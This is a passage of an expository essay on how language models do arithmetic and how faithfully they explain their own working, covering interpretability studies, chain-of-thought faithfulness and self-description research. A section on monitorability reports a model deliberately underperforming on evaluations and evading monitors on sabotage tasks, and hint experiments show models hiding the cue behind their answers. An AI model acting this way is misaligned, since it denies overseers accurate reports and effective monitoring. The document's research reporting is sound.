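Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their prompts was "calc: 36+59=". They found that the model gets 95 neither by using an enormous memorised table of sums nor by adding the ones, carrying and adding the tens, as pupils do. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), mentions both methods as natural guesses.

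When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. Another pathway determines the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate one for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 nearest to 92 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer, so the first pathway can be quite imprecise. It has no step for carrying a 1, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes the sum of the last digits.

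The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the network needs such entries because a feature adds up its inputs and responds if the total is high enough. A feature that responded to every pair of digits with a sum of 5 would respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four digits in the same places, so their combined input to the feature would be the same. At least one of them would therefore set it off too, although their sums are 4 and 6. This is why the network can't get from two digits to their sum in one step and needs features for particular pairs in between.

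The researchers then reversed some of the features.

| Feature reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Number ends in 6 | The model answers 98 |
| Number ends in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | The likely answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Rough size of either number | The size estimate weakens, but the last-digit pathway keeps working |

The 98 looks like the original tens digit followed by the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, removing the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such digit patterns. The experiments are better evidence that the two pathways are separate, since the researchers could disturb either one and leave the other mostly intact.

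The feature for 6 and 9 also responds to text with no visible sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature also responds in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes begins at minute 6 and the next number is 45. One internal state thus helps to produce answers in very different settings, which is the kind of shared cause Evans was looking for.

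### What the model says it did

The researchers also asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, then asked it to explain briefly how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the different wording had not made it switch to the school method.

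Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, written by people who had learned to carry. It learned to add because training adjusted the network whenever it predicted the wrong token, which rewards any method that produces the right number, whether or not the method matches the explanation. This account is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. One test would be to train a model on text in which people explain addition differently and see whether its explanations changed while its pathways stayed the same.

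The model's explanation is partly right, since the 6 and 9 do produce the final 5. But anyone who had never seen inside the model would have given the same explanation, so by the standard Nisbett and Wilson applied to people, it isn't evidence that the model can observe how it computes. The model may also have been explaining why 95 is correct rather than how it got 95. The study reports a single exchange, so it can't show how often such explanations are wrong.

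The researchers report several limits to their method. It gave them a satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. It takes attention as given, so it does not explain why the model moves information from one position to another. In a smaller test model, the best imitation network chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of varied prompts. Anthropic says it takes people a few hours to make sense of a graph. Even for a short prompt, the graph shows only part of the computation, so other processes may contribute to the answer of 95.

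The main features do not seem to depend on Anthropic's model or on the imitation network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked directly at the neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It found neurons for the ones digit and the tens digit of the sum, and some for remainders other than the ones digit, such as whether the sum is odd or even.

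### Adding on a clock face

Before 2025, researchers had their clearest success with much smaller networks that did only modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one such network adds. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), their network had a single layer and worked modulo 113.

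The network treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock face each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, which give the position of a point on a circle, and combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 9 and 5, these give

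cos(270° + 150°) = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

The point with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.866 lies at 60°, which is two o'clock.

The network scores every candidate answer C by cos(A + B − C), where each letter stands for that number's angle on the circle. If the right answer is two o'clock, it scores 1, its neighbours one and three o'clock score 0.866, and eight o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1. The right answer leads by only 0.134. With 113 numbers on the circle, the lead would shrink to less than 0.002, and a little noise could put a wrong answer ahead. So the network uses several circles at once, like clock hands turning at different speeds. If the 12-hour clock has another hand that moves 150° for each hour, three o'clock scores 0.866 on the first hand and −0.866 on the other, for a total of 0. The right answer now scores 2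 and the best wrong one scores 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks in the original study used between three and eight of these speeds, or frequencies.

These networks learned in the opposite order to the people in Logan's theory, who calculate first and remember later. They first memorised the sums in their training data, and much later they could suddenly do sums they had not seen, a jump known as *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method behind this jump had developed gradually while the network still relied on its memorised answers, which training then removed.

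Zhong and colleagues (2023) found networks that added by a different method. They called the rotation method the "Clock" and the other method the "Pizza", and showed that training settings could determine which one a network learned.

Networks can also learn modular multiplication, but their method looked disorderly to earlier researchers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that those researchers had analysed it with mathematics suited to addition, and that the method looks simple with the right tool. The network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7.

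### Numbers on a helix

A language model learns to add from general text, but Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, still found something like the clock in three of them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models represent each number up to 99 both as a position on a line, which rises with the number, and as positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

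The table works through 36 + 59 on the four circles.

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Angles added | What the result says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 195 |

The last circle could in principle identify 95 if the line ruled out 195, but neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, so a slight error would give 94 or 96 instead. On the circle that repeats every 10, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles for this reason, much as people prefer decimal digits to a slide rule.

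To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers saved a model's internal activity for the first number in one sum and inserted it while the model worked on another sum. If the model is doing 21 + 59 and receives the activity for 36, its answer should shift from 80 towards 95. In GPT-J, inserting only the activity predicted by the helix formula had about 86% of the effect of inserting the real activity. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

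They also traced the stages of the sum in GPT-J. Attention in the middle layers brings the two numbers to the last position, the next few layers build the helix for their sum, and the later layers turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities above, which would make it the same method as in the small networks. The evidence is also weaker for the more accurate model. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama, which answered 98.0% of the sums correctly, than in GPT-J, which answered 80.5%. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one of several methods that a model uses together.

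### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, had described arithmetic in language models less tidily, as a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each apply a rough rule. One neuron may promote answers within a certain range, and another answers with a certain pattern of digits. The numbers that one neuron in the paper promotes most strongly include 5, 005 and 05, but also 948 and 891. No single neuron is reliable, but more neurons usually promote the right answer than any wrong one.

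All of these studies found that models work out different properties of the answer in parallel, and none found a model using the school method. Ameisen and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with both the heuristics and the helix. They think the rough and precise pathways in Claude resemble low- and high-precision versions of the clock. But some of Claude's features respond to numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and circles can't easily describe these features.

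The disagreement is partly about words. "A 6 and a 9 give a 5" is a rule of thumb if one looks at a single feature, and a rotation by 324° if one looks at all the pairs of last digits together. But the two descriptions also lead to different predictions. A model that really rotates should add unusual pairs of numbers about as well as common ones, while a model that uses separate rules should fail where no rule applies. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that all three of their models did worse with larger numbers. This is consistent with rules that cover only some sums, though noise in the rotation could have the same effect. The multiplication result is a reason not to assume that a method is a jumble because it looks like one.

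Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, report that models have separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds of an answer. By altering one group, they could selectively change the matching digit. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical article, holds that the parts of an addition circuit are ambiguous on their own but together point clearly to one answer. It argues that such a circuit gives a reason to trust the model with sums it has never seen, which a list of memorised sums would not.

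Networks can also learn to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model that learned multiplication from examples with a space before each digit of the answer. The model used those spaces to hold an explicit carry. The article suggests that large language models lack an explicit carry because their training never forced them to carry systematically.

### Where frontier models go wrong

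A model can add two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit. Long sums are harder because the model has to write the leading digits before the digits that determine whether to carry. *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study by Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), tested models on numbers of 1 to 100 digits. They gave each model 100 sums of each length and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

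Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. In a *misalignment* error, the model adds the numbers as though one of them were shifted sideways. The sum 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but if the first number is shifted one place to the left, the answer becomes 5,679,006. In a *close carry* error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. For example, it might give an answer in the thirties for 10 + 19, or in the twenties for 11 + 19.

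| Developer | Model | Wrong answers that fit one of the two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |

These are shares of each model's mistakes, not of all its sums. Most of Claude's mistakes were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for their successors.

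Some of the misalignments probably come from the way a model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, with any one or two left over at the end, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Mistakes on close carries look more like independent random errors. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, a sum with 15 close carries, which typically has about 75 digits, is right 86% of the time. This formula fitted the results for Gemma 3 27B well and those for some of the other models less well.

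The names of these errors come from the school method, but the errors do not show that the models use it. A pupil who forgets to carry should forget about as often when a column adds up to 15 as when it adds up to 10. The models mostly went wrong at 9 and 10, which are close in size, though only 10 requires a carry. A procedure that estimates sizes would have trouble with exactly those sums. Bie and colleagues looked only at answers, so this is a guess about the procedure, like one made from a cattle buyer's slips.

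*The Shape of Addition* (2026) connects such errors to a model's internal activity. It trains simple classifiers to read the carry from that activity as the model writes each digit. It interprets a digit that is 1 too low as a lost carry, and one that is 1 too high as a carry added by mistake. This interpretation assumes, and the study checks, that the model usually adds the two digits in a column correctly. A model may therefore track something like a carry when it writes a long answer digit by digit, even if it needs none for 36 + 59.

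Bie and colleagues also let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code. It usually wrote a short program to do the sum and was much more accurate. It still made some mistakes, either because it did not use the program or because it miscopied the result.

### "Artificial Addition"

In his 2007 parable *Artificial Addition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagined a world where people have evolved the ability to add but nobody knows how addition works. Engineers build calculators by typing in sums one at a time, for numbers up to a hundred, so entering 200 + 200 produces an error message. Experts propose storing more sums, letting the machine learn from sets of apples or from reading the Web, or training a neural network that will add without its makers ever understanding how.

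Yudkowsky meant all this as a satire on AI research. He thought the experts were looking for ways around their own ignorance when they should have been trying to find out what addition is. He drew two morals: it is dangerous to rely on statements one could not have worked out oneself, and it is dangerous to avoid a basic confusion instead of facing it.

*The world where LLMs are possible*, a reply from 2023, admires Yudkowsky's essay but says that it "aged not so well", because language models learned from the Web, as one of the essay's foolish experts suggested, and became good at many tasks. It argues that the comparison between intelligence and arithmetic fails because language and induction are parts of intelligence but not of arithmetic, so reading the Web is a sensible way to acquire intelligence even though it is a roundabout way to learn addition. The reply adds that language models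 were, ironically, still not very good at calculation, and it does not claim that their success proves Yudkowsky wrong about intelligence.

The later research on arithmetic counts against the parable even if it is read literally. Nanda's network began with stored sums, much like the engineers' calculator, and training turned it into one that could add numbers it had not seen, without anyone supplying the rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add from text, and its makers found out how it adds only by examining it afterwards. But the parable's distinction between a collection of facts and a rule still holds. Someone who has learned to carry can add 100-digit numbers, given enough paper and time, whereas the models that Bie and colleagues tested were generally less reliable on longer numbers.

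### The model and the cattle buyer

Claude resembles the buyer who says he multiplies the weight by the price but starts from a remembered figure and adjusts it. Both get the right answer from a rough estimate and a few memorised facts, but describe the school method when asked how they did it.

The buyer and Claude probably came to this point differently. The buyer probably multiplied step by step when he was learning, so his explanation may accurately describe what he used to do. Nothing in the study of Claude suggests that it ever added by carrying within a forward pass. A model can have a history more like the buyer's, though. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a small model on written working in Indonesian that used a left-to-right addition method from Indonesian schools. The model relied on the written steps at first, but later in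 training it could also retrieve intermediate results without working them out, as Logan's practised adults do.

It is also harder to tell what the model could have reported. A buyer can repeat the numbers that were in his head a few seconds ago. When a model writes an explanation, attention can still reach the internal activity at the positions where it did the sum, so some information about the procedure may be available to it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced the answer 95, but not how it produced the explanation, so it is unclear whether the explanation drew on any of that activity. If the model is asked to write out its working before it answers, each written step becomes part of the text it reads for the next one. It may then actually add 6 and 9, write 15 and carry the 1, just as a buyer may actually multiply if he is given a pencil.

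Researchers can study the model much more easily than the buyer. They can run 10,000 sums on it, since it doesn't tire or learn from them, and they can repeat any of them with a single feature reversed. With the buyer, they have to wait for him to make a mistake or for an unusual lot to come into the ring.

The buyer can stop at the estimate, and when he says "about 770", he tells his neighbour that he estimated. The model has to produce an exact number, and a reader can't tell from the 95 it writes that half of the procedure was an approximation.

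## Getting an accurate account of a model's working

A reader who sees only the answer 95 could try to find out how the model reached it in three ways. He could read the *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that many language models write out before an answer. He could ask the model for an explanation afterwards. Or he could rely on researchers who measure the network from outside, as they did for 36 + 59. A neighbour could study a cattle buyer in much the same ways, by listening to what the buyer mutters during the bidding, questioning him in the car park, or going through his sale records.

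A *faithful explanation* names the factors and steps that produced the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be faithful because the model uses each written step to produce the next.

When a model is asked to explain an answer it has already given, the explanation cannot be what produced the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes the explanation as a separate computation, a further forward pass that starts from the answer already given. It may use the internal states that led to the answer, or it may build a plausible story from the answer alone.

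### Reasoning written before the answer

Asking a model to give its reasons before it answers can change the answer. In a housing experiment, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking for a rationale first changed between a fifth and more than a third of the models' choices. The rationales therefore did more than record choices the models would have made anyway. But this doesn't show that the models chose for the reasons they wrote, because the request itself may have pushed them towards a different option.

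In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a known influence on its answer. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and others looked like leaked answers. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. They adjusted the acknowledgement rates for switches that would have happened by chance.

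Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so about 39% of the time. Both rates were lower on harder questions. The chains that omitted a hint were longer on average than those that mentioned one, so the hints were not left out to save space.

The test may understate how accurately written reasoning reflects a model's working in long calculations. A model can pick up a hinted letter in one forward pass, without writing anything down, but in a long multiplication it may have nowhere to keep its partial products except the chain of thought. The chain of thought should therefore reveal more about the model's working when the model could not solve the problem without it.

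Developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and *monitorability* is how useful the chains are for this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice on sabotage tasks. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

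Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In the company's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the distinction between picking up a hint and doing a long multiplication.

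The design of the network matters too. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses *looped Transformers*, which send their internal states through some of the same layers repeatedly. Such a network can do more work before it writes a token, so less has to appear in the text. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until nobody could read the reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

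### Training a model to describe itself

If models explain themselves badly because they learned to explain by imitating people, researchers could train them on correct explanations of their own behaviour, but the researchers would first need to know those explanations.

Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues solved this in "Self-Interpretability" (2025) by choosing the explanation in advance. Morris had earlier led the study of how well people know their own reasons for choosing a home. The researchers drew up choices between condos, loans, holidays and other things, and gave each attribute a random weight. For condos, natural light might count for a lot and quiet for very little. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on examples of choices that followed these weights, without stating the weights.

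When the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, the reported weights correlated with the trained ones at about 0.5. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for some of the choices, and the correlation for the other choices rose to about 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports on choices for which nobody had given them weights.

The weights were random, so these results could not have come from general knowledge, which was Nisbett and Wilson's main worry about people's reports. But another model that studied the same choices could also estimate the weights, as a researcher does in policy capturing. "Looking Inward" (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, had made a similar comparison and found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, though only on simple tasks.

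*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked models about their internal states as well as their choices. It used three tasks and took the correct answers from existing interpretability methods.

In the first task, a model had to describe what kind of text activates a given feature. If the feature responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good description is "city names". In the second, it had to predict what would happen if researchers changed part of its internal activity, for example by replacing the activity for "Paris" with that for "Rome". In the third, it had to say whether its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt, such as a hint.

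The researchers mainly studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained copies of it and several other models to describe its features, then tested them on held-back features. A language model scored each description against the reference description. To test descriptions of whole internal states, which no model had seen in training, they had a simulator predict from the description where in a text the state would be active, then correlated its predictions with the real activity. The table gives both scores out of 100.

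| Source of the description | New features | Whole internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to describe itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version tuned to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, a model from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| The description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
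| Llama 3.1 8B without this training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have *privileged access* to their own internals, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself more accurately than other models can learn to explain it. They report the same pattern in all three tasks. Llama was clearly better at explaining itself than Qwen was at explaining it and, on whole states, also clearly better than its larger relative. But Llama's predecessor explained it just as well, so the advantage probably comes from having a similar internal code, which close relatives share.

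The larger model was handicapped partly by the need to convert Llama's internal states into its own format, which uses longer lists of numbers. The researchers added a layer to do this. When that layer started from random values, the 70B model scored only 12.6 on whole states. When they trained the layer beforehand to match the two formats, the model scored 33.8. A better conversion layer might close more of the gap.

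The task also differs from explaining an answer the model has just given, because the researchers inserted an internal state into the model's input and asked what it represented. In the addition study, somebody would have had to find the feature for "one number ends in 6, the other in 9" before the model could describe it. The reference descriptions are also imperfect. They came from automated methods and, for new features, predicted activity slightly less well than the trained model's own descriptions did (43.3 against 45.1).

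Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat accurate self-description as consistency between what a model does and what it says it does. Training can then produce that consistency by changing either one. A buyer who wrongly believes that he multiplies could correct his account, or he could start multiplying. If he started multiplying, his account would be true of future sales but still wrong about last week's.

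### States a model can put into words

Llama needed training to describe internal states that researchers picked out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models already have some internal states they can readily put into words. Gurnee and colleagues named these states the *J-space*, after the Jacobian, a table of how a small change in each of several quantities affects several others.

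A small change to a model's internal state at one layer spreads through the later layers and alters the scores of the words the model might write, now or later in the text. The researchers measured these effects in 1,000 texts and averaged them:

J = average of (change in the final state ÷ change in this layer's state)

word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the state at the layer, and W is the table the model uses to turn a final state into word scores. The researchers also rescale the result before applying W. The highest-scoring words are those the state tends to make the model say.

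The average matters because a state can produce a word in one text by accident. Suppose a nudge in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in every text, while a nudge in another raises it by 50 in one text and not at all in the other 999. The average increases are 2 and 0.05. Only the first direction generally makes the model ready to produce "spider". The J-space consists of the states formed by combining a few such word directions, usually no more than 25.

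To check that these states affect the model's answers, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. It chose soccer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, its answer changed to rugby. They also split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 5%.

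The states also contribute to reasoning that the model doesn't write out. When Claude completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the J-space, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that needed an unwritten step like this, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

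The J-space also shows intermediate results in arithmetic. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the J-space showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. A person could report the same results while thinking aloud. They don't reveal how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21, just as Aitken could name the results he had put aside but couldn't explain how he got from one to the next.

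### What lies outside the J-space

More than 90% of the variation in a model's internal activity lies outside the J-space at every layer. Much of it concerns grammar and bookkeeping. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, the model does not need the J-space to speak fluently or recall simple facts. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token across many layers, Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a sentence was grammatical, but its accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. It did better on school mathematics problems if it could write out its steps, which suggests that it used the text for work it would otherwise have done in the J-space.

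One experiment closely resembles the case of a person who has a skill but cannot report it. Claude can continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, so it must track the number of characters in each line. The researchers gave Claude three tasks using a passage with lines of about 46 characters. In each task, they swapped any J-space number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties.

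| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Breaks the line in about the right place | No change |
| Say how long the lines are | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |

No numbers appeared in the J-space while the model was only continuing the passage, but they did when the researchers asked about the length. Similarly, Claude could continue a story in the past tense without "past" appearing in the J-space, but the word appeared when the researchers asked at what time the events took place.

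So a question can make information reportable that was not reportable before. This helps people who want an explanation, but it makes the explanation harder to interpret. When Claude gives the length as 46, it is right, and it would break the line at roughly that length. Yet it can break the line without the J-space number that produces this report. An accurate statement about a quantity can therefore come from a state that the original task did not use.

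This may explain the mismatch in the 36 + 59 study. The model may be able to report the numbers in a sum and the result, but not the pathways that estimate the total and look up the last digit, because those may lie outside the J-space. When asked how it added, it would instead describe the school method it had learned from its training text. If so, asking more insistently would help only if the question brought the missing steps into the J-space, as the question about line length did.

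The evidence does not settle this, because the lens is limited. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists words without showing how they relate. Some of its lists made no sense to the researchers. Swaps worked poorly for number words, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model either works with small integers outside the J-space or represents them inside it in a form the lens misses. They also cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

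### Dehaene and Naccache's commentary

The experiments drew on the *global neuronal workspace* theory, which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. According to the theory, specialised parts of the brain do most of their work unconsciously. A person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace, where many parts of the brain can use it, including those that produce speech.

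Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the finding a landmark. They see close parallels with the brain's global workspace in how the J-space supports verbal reports, serves many tasks and leaves out routine processing. One difference they point out is that the brain's workspace keeps itself active through loops between regions, whereas a forward pass runs through the layers once. Another is that the J-space seems to hold about 25 active words at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory, though many of those words are facets of the same idea. Later analysis suggested about six distinct ideas in total.

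Dehaene and Naccache believe that people can genuinely introspect, but mostly only about slow calculations done one step at a time. For much else, people invent an interpretation, as in the experiments on choice blindness. The two researchers suspect that Claude has a similar limit and cite its account of addition as an example, but say there is not yet enough evidence.

Anthropic invited the commentary and ran some of the tests its authors suggested. Dehaene used Claude to help with the first draft. The same document contains a partial replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on a model that anyone can download. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and their findings about what it can report do not depend on the answer.

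### What would falsify a claim about the real cause

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation uses an internal state by swapping that state and checking whether the explanation changes. In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh argued that such a change is often weaker evidence than it looks and proposed controls that could disprove the claim that the explanation uses the state.

The experimenter supplied a cause for the models' answers. Before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, the experimenter added a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Without this cue, three small models chose that option about 22% of the time. With it, the rate rose by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to explain their answers in a separate turn. Three of the four models in the study attributed their answers to the cue in no more than 1.8% of cases,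 and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

There are two possible reasons the model doesn't mention the cue. The computation that produces its explanation may never use the cue, or may use it without naming it. More transcripts would not show which is right, so researchers have to look inside the network, where three kinds of evidence can mislead them.

| Evidence that an explanation uses the cue | What else could produce it | Control |
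|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect | Those components matter for any fluent text | Test other components of the same kind and general importance |
| Copying activity from the answering pass changes the explanation | Any foreign activity would change it | Copy activity from a pass with a different cue, or none |
| Internal activity reveals the cue, and altering that activity changes the explanation | The cue is present but unused, and any similar change would do | Repeat the procedure with the cue labels shuffled |

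The claim should then rest only on the difference:

specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of its control

The shuffled labels were the most revealing control. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found an internal direction that predicted the cue almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and pushing the activity along it changed the explanation computation more than any other intervention in the study. A random direction with similar geometry had a smaller effect, so an ordinary control would have supported the claim. But a meaningless direction, fitted to shuffled labels, produced 61% to 76% of the original effect.

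In the three main models, none of the three kinds of evidence passed its control. In the fourth, one test passed, but either of two differences might explain the pass. The real intervention and its control changed the network by different amounts, and changing the cue also changed whether the cue agreed with the model's answer.

If a control fails, the verdict is only "not established", because the explanation may still use the cue through a route that nobody tested. Passing the control is not enough if the comparison has other faults. Eftekharizadeh fixed the methods and controls before analysing the final test data, and ran each analysis once, to avoid searching until something worked.

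Davies used his imaginary speaker with the shared nutrient supply to raise the same problem for Evans. In both cases, an effect that seems to depend on information may depend only on where the experimenter interfered.

### Whether a question about reasons asks for causes

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants a justification, meaning reasons that would make the answer sensible if they were true, rather than a description of internal activity. A language model can supply such reasons. People also explain their remarks without describing the activity of their neurons, so Choi thinks it is unfair to say that models cannot explain themselves just because they cannot trace their own mechanism.

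This is a reasonable defence of the model that described carrying the 1. A child who asks why 36 + 59 is 95 needs the school method, and an account of two pathways would only confuse him. The lottery bookies' printed table served their customers in the same way.

But people often ask for reasons because they want to know what would have changed the answer. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) treats "why?" questions as requests for causal information and assumes that listeners often want to control or influence what happens. A patient who asks why a model recommended a drug might want to know whether it would have recommended a different one if he had not mentioned an advertisement, and a good medical case for the drug would not tell him that.

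The patient does not need the full mechanism either. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a causal-mechanistic explanation as one that follows the whole process step by step without gaps. That is a sensible aim for a researcher, but "the advertisement affected my answer" would be enough for the patient, because it names a cause in ordinary language without mentioning features or layers. Choi's contrast between justifications and traces of the mechanism leaves out this middle kind of explanation, which is the kind that was missing in the hint experiments.

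Choi counts a justification as correct if it fits the facts about its subject. When a model reads a false expert opinion and then argues for the wrong option, its justification does not meet this standard. The justification for 36 + 59 is correct, and only somebody who wants to predict the model's mistakes has reason to ask for more than a correct justification.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

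Some systems cannot answer questions about their reasons. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It produces moves and evaluations of positions but no words, so anyone who wants to learn from it must rely on outside measurement.

Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tried this in "Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap" (released in 2023, published in a journal in 2025). Before each move, AlphaZero explores many continuations. The researchers compared its internal activity along the line it rated best with its activity along worse lines, and looked for directions that separated the two. Each direction was a candidate *concept*, perhaps a plan that brings an advantage several moves later.

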